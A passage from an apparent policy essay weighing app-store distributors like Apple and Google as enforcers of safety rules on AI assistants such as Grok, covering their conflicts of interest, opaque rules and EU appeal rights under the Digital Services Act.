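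The most serious objection may be that distributors compete with the assistants they police, which weakens their leverage even when they use it honestly. Apple offers its own assistant, so any action it takes against Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini looks self-interested, and it has to consider how a court would view it. Google will face the same suspicion when it certifies rival assistants for Android in Europe. A distributor without its own assistant would face less suspicion when enforcing safety rules, but few large firms are still in that position.

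Finally, private companies don't have to answer to the public for their rules. Apple tells developers in its guidelines that it will reject anything "over the line", and explains where the line is with a judge's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". The public learned of Apple's threat to remove Grok months later, and only because senators had asked and a journalist obtained the reply. Google's dealings with xAI remain unknown.

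The objection is strongest in the United States. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms handle content, requires large app stores to give developers reasons when they remove an app and to let them appeal. A right like that would be of some use to the developer who feared bankruptcy over an unexplained rejection. It doesn't help people harmed by an app that a store keeps, such as the women whose photos Grok altered. They have to rely on prosecutors, regulators and their own lawsuits.
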